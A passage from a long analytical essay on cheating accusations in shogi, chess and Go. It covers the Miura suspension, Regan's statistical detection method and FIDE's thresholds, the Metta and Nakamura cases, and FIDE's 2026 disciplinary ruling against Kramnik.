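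The directors would have had to weigh the cost of delay against the harm of a wrong decision. Let p be the probability that Miura had cheated, H the harm from letting a cheat play, I the harm from removing an innocent player and D the cost of postponement. If the panel could reach the right answer, the expected costs would be

playing: pH,

removal: (1 − p)I,

postponement: D.

Suppose, using invented figures, that H and I are both 200 million yen and that delay costs 40 million in cancelled venues, broadcasts and travel. Postponement is then the cheapest option whenever p is between 20% and 80%. The directors therefore needed only to recognise that they were unsure whether Miura had cheated, without estimating how likely it was. The Yomiuri might have put the cost of a delay much higher, since it had a newspaper to fill and hotels booked. If delay cost more than 100 million yen, postponement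 would never be the cheapest option.

If the panel had still been unable to decide by the new date, the association should have let Miura play under supervision. The association wanted to remove him, so it should have had to produce the evidence.

If the match really could not be postponed, the directors could have replaced him for that match alone. They could have announced that they had reached no conclusion about cheating, let him play in other tournaments with a search before each game, and promised to pay his guaranteed fee if the panel cleared him. An innocent player would still have missed his title match, but he would have avoided the rest of the suspension, and the public would have had less reason to treat the decision as a finding of guilt.

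The panel's view that there was no real alternative is therefore hard to accept for the whole penalty. It is easier to accept if the directors regarded Watanabe's refusal and the starting date as fixed. They could have challenged both, although the Yomiuri would have had to agree to a new date.

### How far the courts review a suspension

Miura settled, so no court ruled on his suspension, but a later case gives some idea of how one might have approached it. Ichirō Hiura, an 8-dan, played with his nose outside his face mask during the pandemic. Referees declared four of his games lost in January and February 2023, and the association then suspended him for three months. He sued for 3.79 million yen, and the Tokyo District Court gave its judgment on 18 October 2024 (Courts of Japan, 2024).

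The association argued that the suspension was an internal matter that the courts should not review. The court disagreed because professionals have to play in all the official tournaments and depend on the payments for their living, so a suspension affects more than their standing within the association. A court can therefore decide whether the penalty was lawful. But the association has reasonable discretion in running its tournaments, so a judge considers whether it exceeded that discretion, not whether a different penalty would have been better.

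Hiura lost in court under that test. The association had adopted a written mask rule a year earlier, explained it to members and posted it outside the playing rooms. In the first game, the referee warned him three times in half an hour, the third time adding that he could lose the game, and then declared it lost. The rule didn't mention noses, but the court thought it reasonable for an association without medical expertise to follow the government's advice on how to wear a mask. The court found no evidence that the association had singled him out. Before the suspension, the ethics committee had heard from him and recommended a ban of limited length, leaving the board to set the period in line with precedent.

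Miura's suspension would have been harder to defend than Hiura's on several of these points. Hiura had openly done what the association accused him of, whereas Miura denied the allegation and the evidence was circumstantial. Hiura had received repeated warnings about a written rule, while the rules at the time of Miura's case allowed him to leave the board. There is no sign that an ethics committee considered Miura's case before the directors suspended him. But the association could have cited the emergency and the panel's opinion that its response was appropriate. Judges who respect an association's discretion might have given that opinion considerable weight.

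The two suspensions were of similar length, 89 days for Hiura and 81 for Miura, but Miura lost far more income, so a court that considered only the number of days would badly underestimate the harm to him. Hiura missed three games worth 268,000 yen in fees. Miura missed a title match that, at today's rates, would have paid him more than eighty times as much even if he had lost.

The judgment also shows that a court can remedy only some harms. Hiura asked for a declaration that he still belonged in his former league class without a demerit point. The court dismissed the request without ruling on its merits, because judges would have had to assess how he might have done in the forfeited games and compare his results with other players'. Miura had recovered his league place because the association chose to protect it. A court could have awarded him damages, but it would probably have been just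 as reluctant to decide who would have won the Ryūō.

An ordinary lawsuit would also have been too slow to save the match. Hiura's complaint reached the association in July 2023, and he waited fifteen months for a judgment.

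## Can a player's moves prove computer help?

The lawyers who cleared Hiroyuki Miura decided that the match rates in his games did not establish cheating. In chess, however, FIDE will presume that a player cheated from the moves alone if they are improbable enough for someone with that rating. FIDE relies on a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master. Much of his method corrects the plain match rate.

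### Why a raw match rate misleads

Honest players often choose the same moves as engines. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, puts the expected match rate at 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800. A player rated about 2100 matches roughly half the time. Treating each move as a coin toss, the chance that this player matches the engine on at least 21 of 30 analysed moves (70%) is 2.1% in a single game, but the chance of at least one such game in 50 is 66%. An accuser who searches a season of an honest player's games will therefore usually find one that looks suspicious.

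Obvious moves, such as recapturing a queen, account for part of this agreement. Regan estimates that if a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, the match rate in the other positions ranges from just under 25% for the weakest of these players to just over 50% for the elite.

Memorised openings have a similar effect. Regan and Haworth (2011) left the first eight moves of every game out of their model in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, but professionals often prepare further than that. Investigators can check where a game departed from earlier published games, but not what a player studied at home.

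The result also depends on the engine and how long it runs, because an engine's top-ranked move can change as it searches deeper. Suppose the top rank switches between two moves in 10 of 30 positions, and the player chooses each equally often. An investigator who uses only the engine's final choice will count about five matches in those positions. One who accepts any move that was briefly ranked first will count ten, which raises the match rate for the game by 17 percentage points. Regan avoids this by fixing the procedure in advance. He runs the engine long enough for its choice to settle, but not much longer than a cheat could plausibly have waited.

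Players who train with engines also start to play like them. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), a study of cheat detection, describes how Go players could at first recognise an engine by its quick exchanges and whole-board balance, until people adopted the same techniques. It concludes that fully automatic detection is not possible. Investigators need at least a baseline from recent games, because a rate of matching an engine's moves that was extraordinary in 2015 may now result from ordinary study.

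### From engine scores to a z-score

Regan's model estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move in a position. The engine first rates all the reasonable moves, whereas a plain match rate uses only its favourite. Let v₀ be the value of the best move in pawns and vᵢ the value of another move. Regan and Haworth found that people pay less attention to small differences when one side is far ahead, so they scale the difference:

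δᵢ = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), from vᵢ to v₀.

A tenth of a pawn counts as about 0.095 in a level position but only 0.034 when the player is two pawns ahead.

The model describes a player's skill with two numbers. The sensitivity, s, is small for someone who notices slight differences between moves, and the consistency, c, is large for someone who reliably avoids poor ones. They turn each scaled difference into a weight between 0 and 1:

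yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)ᶜ).

The probability of each move then follows from

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

If two moves are equally good, δ is 0, y is 1 and the model gives both the same probability. As a move gets worse, y shrinks, the exponent grows and the probability falls.

To find s and c for each level of skill, Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players with nearly equal ratings. Their values for 2006 to 2009 were s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.143 and c = 0.464 for players rated 2000. In an invented position, the best move keeps the game level, the second-best loses a tenth of a pawn, the third loses half a pawn, and nothing else is worth considering. The model gives these probabilities:

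| Rating | Best move | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 67% | 31% | 2% |
| 2000 | 60% | 32% | 8% |

A 700-point rating gap changes the chance of playing the best move by only seven percentage points here. A single good move is therefore very weak evidence of who or what chose it, so the model needs many positions.

The last step is to add up the probabilities. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, takes the expected number of matches as the sum of p₀ over all the positions, and its variance as the sum of p₀(1 − p₀). If M is the actual number of matches,

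z = (M − Σp₀) / √Σp₀(1 − p₀).

Suppose that a player matches the engine on 134 of 200 moves, or 67%. Suppose also that, without computer help, the chance of a match is 0.45 in a difficult position and 0.75 in an easier one. If 120 of the positions were difficult and 80 were easier, the expected number of matches is 114, the standard deviation is 6.7 and z is 3.0, which is a one-in-740 event. But if only 60 were difficult and 140 were easier, the expected number is 132 and z is 0.3, so the same match rate would be ordinary.

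### How far to trust the baseline

On average, the model predicts match rates well. For players rated 2700 in 2006 to 2009, Regan and Haworth projected a rate of 56.2% and observed 56.3%. For those rated 1600, they projected 44.0% and observed 42.9%. Most of their projections were slightly too high, which favours an accused player because it makes a high match rate look less surprising.

The spread around the average is harder to estimate. The formula treats every move as a separate decision, although several moves in a row often belong to one plan. In 2012 Regan found that the margins of error around his move-based ratings were too narrow, and proposed multiplying them by 1.4. If the z-score of 3.0 in the example needed the same correction, it would fall to 2.1, and the chance of an honest player doing so well would rise from one in 740 to about one in 60.

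Official ratings can also be badly out of date, especially for young players who improve faster than their ratings. In *should these quantities be linear* (2023), Regan describes correcting such ratings himself for almost three years. At the Biel Masters tournament, he raised the ratings of 54 of the 98 players by an average of 242 points. These changes brought the field's average rating to 2408, close to the 2383 he estimated from the moves.

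Without the correction for rating lag, honest juniors would look suspicious. The expected match rate rises by about 22 percentage points between ratings of 1400 and 2800, so a lag of 242 rating points lowers a player's expected rate by about 3.8 percentage points. That adds 1.3 to the z-score over 300 moves and 2.4 over 1,000 moves. More games reduce the effect of luck but increase the effect of an error in the expected rate on the z-score.

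Nothing in the formulas is specific to chess, and Regan and Haworth expected them to work for other games. But other associations would find it hard to establish a baseline. Regan and Haworth used more than 6,000 games, with at least 5,000 positions for each rating level. Shogi professionals have no official ratings, so the Japan Shogi Association would have to build a rating system before it could say how often a player of a given strength should match an engine.

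### FIDE's thresholds

Regan's system has two stages. The first is a quick screening test that uses broad averages for each rating to place every player on a scale where 50 is the expected score and 5 is the standard deviation. The results can be ready within an hour of the games finishing. A score below 60 is normal. A score of 65 occurs by chance for about one player in 750, so a very large event should produce one or two even if everybody is honest.

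The full test examines the particular positions a player faced and takes hours per game. According to Regan, it most often shows that the positions were more forcing than usual, and a player with a screening score above 65 can then test as normal. He accepts only the full test as support for a statistical judgment, and he has resisted making it available on demand at tournaments to prevent "a rush to judgment".

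The full test combines three measures. One counts matches with the engine's first choice, another counts moves that are equal to it in value, and the third measures the average size of a player's errors. Under the regulations in force since November 2024, FIDE applies these thresholds to the combined z-score:

| Situation | z-score | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | about 1 in 93,000 |
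| Over the board, no other evidence | 5.00 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| In support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 |

A player above either of the first two thresholds has to prove innocence if the Fair Play Commission brings a case. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) contained the same numbers, and the decisions FIDE (2026) listed for its meetings up to September 2026 do not change them. Regan's method is still the only one approved.

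Shifting the burden of proof to the accused player is a serious step, because an honest player may have little evidence to offer. A physical search or a video of the game would help, as would evidence that the player's rating was out of date or that the disputed moves came from home preparation. Without any of these, the player can only dispute the statistical evidence.

The probability is also difficult to check. Regan says that FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. If the bell curve were exactly right, a score of z = 5 would occur by chance about once in 35 years. But his own screening in 2023 gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above normal, to a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points out of 9. That was a screening result, and the full test is used partly to explain such cases. Still, it is a reason not to take "one in 3.5 million" literally.

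### One hundred cheats among 100,000 performances

The probability that a player cheated depends partly on how common cheating is, so even a correct z-score does not give that probability by itself. Suppose that FIDE tests 100,000 performances, of which 100 are assisted, and that a threshold of z = 3 flags 90 of those. An honest performance exceeds z = 3 with a probability of 0.00135, so the test also flags about 135 of the 99,900 honest performances. Of the about 225 performances flagged, only 90, or 40%, were assisted.

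The table extends the example to other thresholds. It assumes that assisted players' z-scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.28 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a 90% catch rate at z = 3.

| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Cheats caught | Share of those flagged who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 620 | 96 | 13% |
| 3.00 | 135 | 90 | 40% |
| 4.25 | 1.1 | 51 | 98% |
| 4.50 | 0.3 | 41 | 99% |
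| 5.00 | 0.03 | 24 | 99.9% |

At z = 4.5, the test is expected to flag fewer than one honest player, but it misses 59 of the 100 cheaters. At FIDE's over-the-board threshold, it misses 76.

These percentages describe everyone above a threshold. A player who only just reaches it is more likely to be honest than the group as a whole. On the same assumptions, the odds that a player with a score of exactly z cheated are

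prior odds × exp(4.28z − 9.16).

With prior odds of 1 to 999, a player who scores exactly 3 has a 4% chance of having cheated, far below the 40% for all players who score 3 or more. A commission that quotes the 40% figure against that player would greatly overstate its case.

The formula also helps to judge FIDE's thresholds. Regan thinks that about one in 10,000 players cheats over the board, perhaps as many as one in 5,000, and about one in 50 online. If a commission wants to be 99% sure, the required score in this example is 5.4 at one in 10,000 and 4.1 at one in 50. FIDE's thresholds are close to these, at 5.00 over the board and 4.25 online. On Regan's estimates, it makes sense to require a higher score over the board because cheating is rarer there, even though officials can search players there.

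Other evidence can make a much lower score meaningful. Suppose that arbiters see a pattern of absences in half of all cheats but only 1% of honest players. A player who shows the pattern then has 50 times the odds of having cheated. Among players above z = 2.5 as a group, this raises the share who cheated from 13% to 89%. For a player at exactly 2.5, the probability is still only about 19%, so a score at FIDE's lowest threshold should lead to a debate about the other evidence rather than decide the case. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the absences are independent evidence, which the impressions of Miura's colleagues were not.

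### The Metta case

In 2018, a European Go league had to judge an accusation based on how closely a player's moves matched an engine's, without an established model or an agreed threshold. Carlo Metta played for Italy in the European Team Championship, held on the Go server Pandanet. After Israel protested about his game against Reem Ben David, the league's referee compared his play with that of Leela, a Go program, and decided that he had used it. Pandanet (2018) announced the ruling on 25 March. Metta forfeited all his games that season and was banned for that season and the next.

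The appeals commission reversed the ruling on 18 May. It thought the referee had acted in good faith, because Metta's results had been exceptional and the analysis seemed to support the protest. But Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal* accepts that Italy had exposed weaknesses in the analysis and was right to question its conclusions. The commission did not think the case had been proved beyond reasonable doubt, and considered such proof "hard if not impossible" to obtain for online games with the tools then available.

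One weakness was the lack of a comparison with other players. A contributor to the forum thread *Decision* applied a similar measure to another of Metta's games, a win over Andrey Kulkov. Metta played one of Leela's top three moves 43 times out of 50, and Kulkov did so 40 times. On first choices alone, Kulkov matched more often, 34 times to Metta's 31. A difference of three moves in 50 could easily be due to chance. The comparison shows how often an apparently honest player can match the engine when any of three moves counts, but it doesn't clear Metta of using help against Ben David, because it comes from a different game.

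The referee also had little experience to draw on. Vazquez Nunez notes that open-source engines based on AlphaGo's methods had existed for only about a month at the time of the disputed game, although the older Leela was already available. Nobody had collected match rates for strong European amateurs over a long period.

The commission recommended that players record themselves on camera, which would have given officials new evidence to review after a complaint. For the next season, Pandanet asked every player to confirm that they would not use outside help and would accept the decisions of an arbitration board. This pledge made the rules clearer but did not provide new evidence.

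Kim Eun-ji's 2020 confession to using computer help offers a rare chance to check how visible such help is in a Go player's moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared the quality of her moves with that of an engine's. Her moves were worse than the engine's by an average of 1.02 in the game where she cheated and 2.35 in her other games. The difference was statistically significant, but individual moves varied so much that the two sets overlapped heavily. If she made about 50 moves in the game, and her honest games varied as much as the variation in her honest moves would predict, she played only about 2.2 standard deviations better than usual. On that rough estimate, her admitted cheating would fall below FIDE's threshold for supporting evidence.

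### Nakamura's winning streaks

Winning streaks are weaker evidence than moves, because they do not show how the player won. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik suggested that a run by Hikaru Nakamura on Chess.com was improbable enough to investigate. Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, had scored 45.5 points out of 46 in three-minute games.

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, argue that this is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an honest player would produce the evidence with the chance that someone who produced it is honest. Nakamura's rating on the site was about 3300 and his opponents averaged 2933. From the difference, they put his chance of winning each game at 89%, and the chance of 45 wins in 46 games at

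46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 = 0.0286.

They then assume that a cheat would be certain to produce such a run, which is the assumption least favourable to Nakamura. If there are N honest players for every cheat, the odds that he was honest are N × 0.0286 to 1. They base N on the former world champion Viswanathan Anand's estimate that one online player in 10,000 cheats, which gives odds of 286 to 1, or a 99.6% chance that Nakamura did not cheat. If about one player in 500 cheats, the chance falls to 93.5%.

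The chance that the player was honest depends heavily on the assumed rate of cheating. Regan's estimate of one online cheat in 50 would reduce the chance of honesty from 99.6% to 58%. His estimate is for online chess generally, and there is no particular reason to apply it to a leading grandmaster with a great deal to lose. But the 99.6% comes mostly from Anand's estimate rather than the games.

Nakamura had a different answer, which was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this too. They cite the likelihood principle, under which the reason for stopping the collection of data does not affect what the data mean. However, choosing the most striking run from a long record is not the same as stopping early. The relevant question is how likely an honest player is to have such a run *somewhere* in the record. If 3,500 games form 76 separate blocks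 of 46, and each block has a 2.86% chance, the probability of at least one such run is

1 − (1 − 0.0286)⁷⁶ = 89%.

The run is then almost what one would expect. Even if one player in 50 cheats, the chance that Nakamura was honest rises from 58% to 98%, so his objection helps him more than the paper acknowledges. Both calculations are rough because they treat his expected score as his chance of winning, which ignores draws and makes long runs look more likely. They also assume that his opponents were equally weak throughout, which they will not have been.

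FIDE's Fair Play Commission also consulted experts for its disciplinary case against Kramnik. The ethics commission's 2026 decision, *Case no. 12/2025*, summarises their findings. The statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal had already analysed Nakamura's streaks. Regan and Jeff Sonas, a specialist in chess ratings, checked his work and rejected Kramnik's criticisms of it. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, separately analysed the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com, using Kramnik's parameters, and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. All four experts considered Nakamura's streaks compatible with honest play.

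Regan also examined the moves in Nakamura's games from Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event, and found no evidence of cheating. This analysis matters more than the arguments about streaks because it tests directly for engine-like play. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) recounts that Chess.com reached the same conclusion after generating nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games.

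Regan, Smerdon and Sonas also objected to Kramnik's use of performance ratings. A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score they got, and it becomes unstable when the score is nearly perfect. The usual formula gives Nakamura a performance rating of about 3717 for scoring 45.5 out of 46. If he had lost the one game he drew, it would have been about 3594, more than 120 points lower.

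Kramnik replied that the experts had misrepresented his method, which he used to find "overperforming" streaks and not just winning ones. He accused Regan of bias and called Smerdon's and Rosenthal's research flawed. The ethics commission praised the experts' report but held that it could not definitively prove his system unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed how it worked. The same lack of disclosure means that his system gives nobody else grounds for suspecting a player.

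### Checking a player after every game

The more often officials test a player, the more likely it is that an honest player will get a high score by chance. Turk and Polson propose a test that allows for this. After each game, it measures how unusual the play would be for an honest player and converts the result into a factor. A typical game gives a factor of about 0.64, and a game that an honest player would produce once in a hundred gives about 4.45. The test multiplies the factors and flags the player if the product reaches 100.

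The rule works like a series of fair bets against the player's honesty. A gambler who starts with one coin and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 coins, however long the betting lasts. An honest player therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged. Unlike a total number of matches, the test result also depends on the order of a player's good and bad moves.

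Turk and Polson tried the test on simulated players. It flagged none of the 400 honest players in matches of up to 60 games. It caught 98% of the players with blatant help, half of them within about 14 games, but only 46% of those with moderate help and fewer than 3% of those with mild or subtle help. When comparing single games, it ranked even a blatantly assisted game as more suspicious than an honest one only 71% of the time.

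Turk and Polson also simulated honest players with the accuracy of Magnus Carlsen and Nakamura. The test flagged one of 300 matches for the simulated Carlsen and none of 400 runs of 46 games for the simulated Nakamura. These results suggest that it rarely flags very strong players who are honest, but the simulated cheats had exactly the pattern that the test was designed to find. Turk and Polson accept that it still needs trials on real games, and they warn that passing does not prove a player innocent.

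A 1% error rate is also far too high for convictions, so the test would be more useful for deciding whom to watch. An association that monitored 10,000 honest players could flag up to 100 of them. To match FIDE's standard of one in 3.5 million, it would have to wait until the test's total reached 3.5 million instead of 100. That would take about 48 games instead of 15, at the rate evidence accumulated against the blatant cheats.

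### The cheats who stay below the line

Strict thresholds harm honest players too, because they lose games and prize money to the cheats who escape. Such thresholds also favour skilful cheats, since a strong professional needs less help than an amateur. The players who can do the most damage at the top of the game may therefore leave the least evidence in their moves. In the example of 100,000 performances, FIDE's over-the-board threshold misses three-quarters of the cheats, and real cheats who use little help would escape more often.

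Lowering the threshold would not solve this without harming too many honest players. In the same example, going from 5.00 to 3.00 catches 66 more cheats but flags 135 honest players, any of whom could lose a title and a living. The cheats who are hardest to detect would still mostly escape, because their scores look like those of honest players having a good tournament, and a rule that convicted them on their moves would also convict those honest players.

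More games can help detect a player who cheats regularly. If someone averages z = 2 per event and the events are of similar size, the combined score after n events is 2√n, which is 4.0 after four events and 5.3 after seven. Investigators must include every event, not just the suspicious ones. They must also keep the player's rating up to date, because an improving junior with an outdated rating will build up a high score in the same way.

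Moderate scores are better used to direct arbiters' attention than to decide guilt. If a player at a small tournament has a screening score of 65, Regan advises arbiters to be vigilant and to watch the spectators as well as the players. An extra search takes a few minutes of an honest player's time, so it needs much weaker grounds than a ban. Since 2014 Regan has intended to put the screening software on a server that every registered arbiter could use. By April 2025 FIDE had not provided one.

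## Should cheating suspicions be made public?

Any statistical threshold strict enough to protect honest players will miss some cheats. A professional who believes a rival has cheated undetected can complain privately or make the suspicion public. Hiroyuki Miura's colleagues took their suspicions about him to the shogi association in private. Magnus Carlsen, the Go player Yang Dingxin and Vladimir Kramnik made theirs public between 2022 and 2025. Their associations later penalised all three, though Carlsen only for leaving a tournament.

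### Silence and exposure

Accusers say they go public because nothing happens otherwise. FIDE keeps its investigations confidential until they end, so a player who complains may hear nothing for months. Online platforms disclose even less. Chess.com does not normally announce why it has closed an account, and it has let some titled players return after a private confession. Kramnik argues that Chess.com's contracts also stop many prominent players from speaking out. Even without such a clause, a professional who earns money from a platform's events has good reason not to criticise it.

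From outside, a careful inquiry that finds nothing looks the same as no inquiry. Let a be the probability, in the complainant's mind, that the association ignores complaints, and s the chance that a properly handled complaint produces no public result. After n complaints with no visible result, the probability that the association ignores them becomes

a / [a + (1 − a)sⁿ].

If a is 30% and s is 90%, one complaint met with silence raises the probability only to 32%, but ten raise it to 55%. Someone who complains often can therefore reasonably come to distrust the association. But if the complaints are weak, so that s is 99%, ten silences raise the probability only to 32%. Persistent accusers tend to overrate their own evidence, so they read too much into the silence.

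Associations argue that naming a player is itself a punishment. Organisers may withdraw invitations and followers may turn hostile before anyone examines the evidence. The accused player can't prove that they didn't cheat, particularly in online games played alone at home, and if they are later cleared, the news attracts less attention than the accusation did.

Publishing a list of suspects makes this worse. Suppose an accuser names twelve players and each has a 10% chance of having cheated. The probability that at least one cheated is 72%, so the accuser is probably right that the event has a problem. But on average, almost eleven of the twelve are innocent.

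### FIDE's rules for accusers

FIDE's disciplinary code forbids "false or unjustified" accusations, and also "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusations of cheating. Penalties for such accusations have become heavier. In one of the earliest cases, during Kramnik's 2006 world championship match against Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, complained about how often Kramnik visited his private toilet. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission rules on Short and Topalov/Danailov* (2007) reports that Topalov and Danailov received severe reprimands for accusing Kramnik of cheating.

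The later penalties below come from the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *List of Decisions*.

| Case | Accuser | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Natalia Zhukova and others | Mihaela Sandu | Suspended three-month ban, reprimands and warnings |
| 2017 | Evgeniy Solozhenkin | A 13-year-old girl | 18-month ban, half of it suspended |
| 2023 | Carlsen | Hans Niemann | €10,000 fine, for withdrawing |
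| 2025 | Kramnik | Daniel Naroditsky, David Navara and others | Two-year ban with one year suspended, and unpaid service |

These rules protect players only if people can safely report honest suspicions. A player who risks a ban for being wrong will keep quiet about a real cheat, so associations have to judge accusers on whether they had reasonable grounds and raised them responsibly, not on whether they were right.

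### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Carlsen, then world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. He gave no reason, but posted a clip of a football manager saying he would be in big trouble if he spoke. Two weeks later Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after making one move.

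Niemann said he had used an engine in online games when he was 12 and 16, but never over the board. On 26 September Carlsen said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Carlsen cited Niemann's unusual progress and apparent lack of tension during their game, and added that he could not say more without Niemann's permission.

Chess.com closed Niemann's account the day after the game and published a 72-page report in October. The company concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money and the latest in August 2020. It said it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other over-the-board game.

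Publicity therefore revealed something that Niemann's opponents had an interest in knowing and that Chess.com had kept private for two years. But Chess.com's long report was about old online games, while Carlsen had raised a question about what happened in St Louis. Thousands of people read the report with that question in mind, so it was bound to strengthen a suspicion that it did not support. Chess.com was also an awkward publisher because it was in the middle of buying Carlsen's company, Play Magnus.

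Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Hikaru Nakamura and others for $100 million in a federal court in Missouri, alleging that they had defamed him and conspired to shut him out of professional chess. In June 2023 the judge dismissed the competition-law claims and declined to rule on the defamation claims, which Niemann could have pursued in a state court. The parties settled in August, so no court decided whether the accusation was defamatory. Chess.com restored Niemann's account, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

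FIDE's ethics commission ruled in December 2023, fifteen months after the game. It fined Carlsen for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel in Kramnik's case, later said the commission had recognised a middle category, where a player has enough grounds for reasonable suspicion but an inquiry finds no cheating.

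That category is sensible, and Niemann's admitted history gave Carlsen more to go on than most accusers have. But the fine did little to discourage imitators. Carlsen could easily afford €10,000, and a less famous player who left a tournament in the same way would not have prompted a 72-page report or a FIDE investigation.

### Yang Dingxin's challenge

In December 2022 the Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's leading Go player, in the semi-final of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. They played online under supervision. Yang, a 9-dan who had won an international title, then accused Li on social media of using an engine. He proposed a twenty-game match against Li with all signals blocked, and offered to give up competition for life if his accusation was wrong.

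The Chinese Weiqi Association investigated and found no evidence that Li had cheated. It suspended Yang for six months for making the accusation. Li kept his place in the final, which he lost to Byun Sang-il of South Korea in 2023.

The association was right to reject Yang's match as a way to settle the matter. Even if Li was honest and the two were equally strong, he would have had about a 13% chance of winning seven games or fewer. A bad result would have made him look guilty, and a good one could not have shown what he did against Shin, because it would only have shown that he played well in the new match.

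The association's answer was also hard to check, because the association has apparently not released the recordings, the analysis of Li's moves or a full account of how the room was supervised. Both players' supporters had to take its word. Li, more than anyone, needed it to explain in detail why it had cleared him, because his accuser was a teammate who knew his play well and had staked his own career on the accusation.

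### Two years of posts about named players

Kramnik's campaign lasted far longer and involved many more people. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* details a complaint by FIDE's Management Board about his posts on X from September 2023 to 21 October 2025. Most of them were about Chess.com's Titled Tuesday, which Kramnik called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under that label, with the word "Enjoy".

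The board said he presented undefined measures, such as an average number of blunders, next to players' names and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. It regarded this as a way to imply guilt without taking responsibility for accusing anyone. The Fair Play Commission filed a second complaint in December 2025, adding that he had targeted children as young as ten, threatened critics with legal action and filed formal complaints against Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician who had disagreed with him.

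Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher of online chess, was one of Kramnik's main targets. Kramnik suggested that Naroditsky had an engine running on a second monitor during a game, and asked Chess.com whether it had allowed this. Naroditsky denied cheating. Kenneth Regan examined Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games and found no evidence of cheating.

The harm to Navara, a Czech grandmaster, is the best documented. He told FIDE that the accusations had severely affected his sleep and concentration, and that he had suffered panic attacks and, in mid-June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. He also said that his rating for rapid games, which have shorter time limits, had dropped by 68 points. A drop of that size lowers a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.50 to about 0.40. Nobody can say how much of Navara's drop came from the accusations.

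Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Three people who knew him said the allegations had distressed him deeply and that he had become obsessed with proving his innocence. ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE* reports that in his last stream he spoke of the severe strain the allegations had caused him. These accounts are not evidence of what caused his death. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death only as context and did not suggest Kramnik had caused it. The ethics commission made no finding on its cause. Kramnik denied any link.

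### Kramnik's defence

Kramnik said he had accused nobody. He described his figures as preliminary findings that warranted an investigation, which neither FIDE nor Chess.com had carried out, and said FIDE had ignored his offers to work together. He argued that other people were responsible if they read more into his posts. He maintained that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the tournament, not its players, and that he had used it only a few times.

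Kramnik said that he wrote one ironic post, congratulating a player who had won 66 of 78 games in five hours, only because Chess.com had not answered earlier requests to look into similar results. He said that in Naroditsky's case he wanted a technical explanation of how an engine on a second monitor could follow a live game automatically. He also submitted documents meant to show that Naroditsky had repeatedly insulted him and questioned his mental health.

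Kramnik said that his exchanges with Navara had been respectful and that Navara had misunderstood one of his posts. He added that Navara had publicly blamed his distress on FIDE. In June 2025 Kramnik announced a defamation suit in Geneva against Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom.

The ethics commission's findings give some support to his point about unanswered complaints. Two of the three panel members dismissed a charge that he had breached his duty of integrity, finding that he had proactively offered FIDE his cooperation, "an offer that nothing came of". If FIDE had examined his data in 2023, it could have told him privately where he was wrong, or discovered that some of his cases deserved attention.

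But when the Fair Play Commission questioned him in 2025, he refused to answer. He had first agreed to respond and obtained an extension until 5 December, but then objected that the commission could investigate only specific cheating incidents in FIDE events. The ethics panel rejected this argument because the fair play regulations expressly cover false accusations. He had complained for two years that nobody would look at his evidence, so his refusal to explain it badly weakened his case.

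### What the panel decided

The panel of three decided eleven charges on 3 July 2026. Arfa dissented on five, each time in favour of acquittal. Alan Borda dissented on four. He would have convicted Kramnik on three but acquitted him of failing to cooperate. Ali Nihat Yazici was in the majority throughout.

| Charge | Result | Dissenting member |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying, including online | Guilty, 3–0 | None |
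| Failing to be a role model | Guilty, 3–0 | None |
| Disrespect for others' dignity | Guilty, 2–1 | Arfa |
| Harassment and vilification | Guilty, 2–1 | Arfa |
| Psychological abuse | Guilty, 2–1 | Arfa |
| False or unjustified accusations | Guilty, 2–1 | Arfa |
| Reckless or unfounded cheating accusations | Guilty, 2–1 | Arfa |
| Failure to cooperate | Guilty, 2–1 | Borda |
| Breach of integrity and honesty | Not guilty, 2–1 | Borda |
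| Breach of accountability | Not guilty, 2–1 | Borda |
| Harm to reputations | Not guilty, 2–1 | Borda |

All three agreed that Kramnik's posts were bullying because they formed a sustained pattern and he continued after it was clear how people were reacting. They judged his intent by what a reasonable person would have understood, so it didn't help him that he had not meant to bully anyone. They also gave weight to the imbalance between a former world champion and the players he named.

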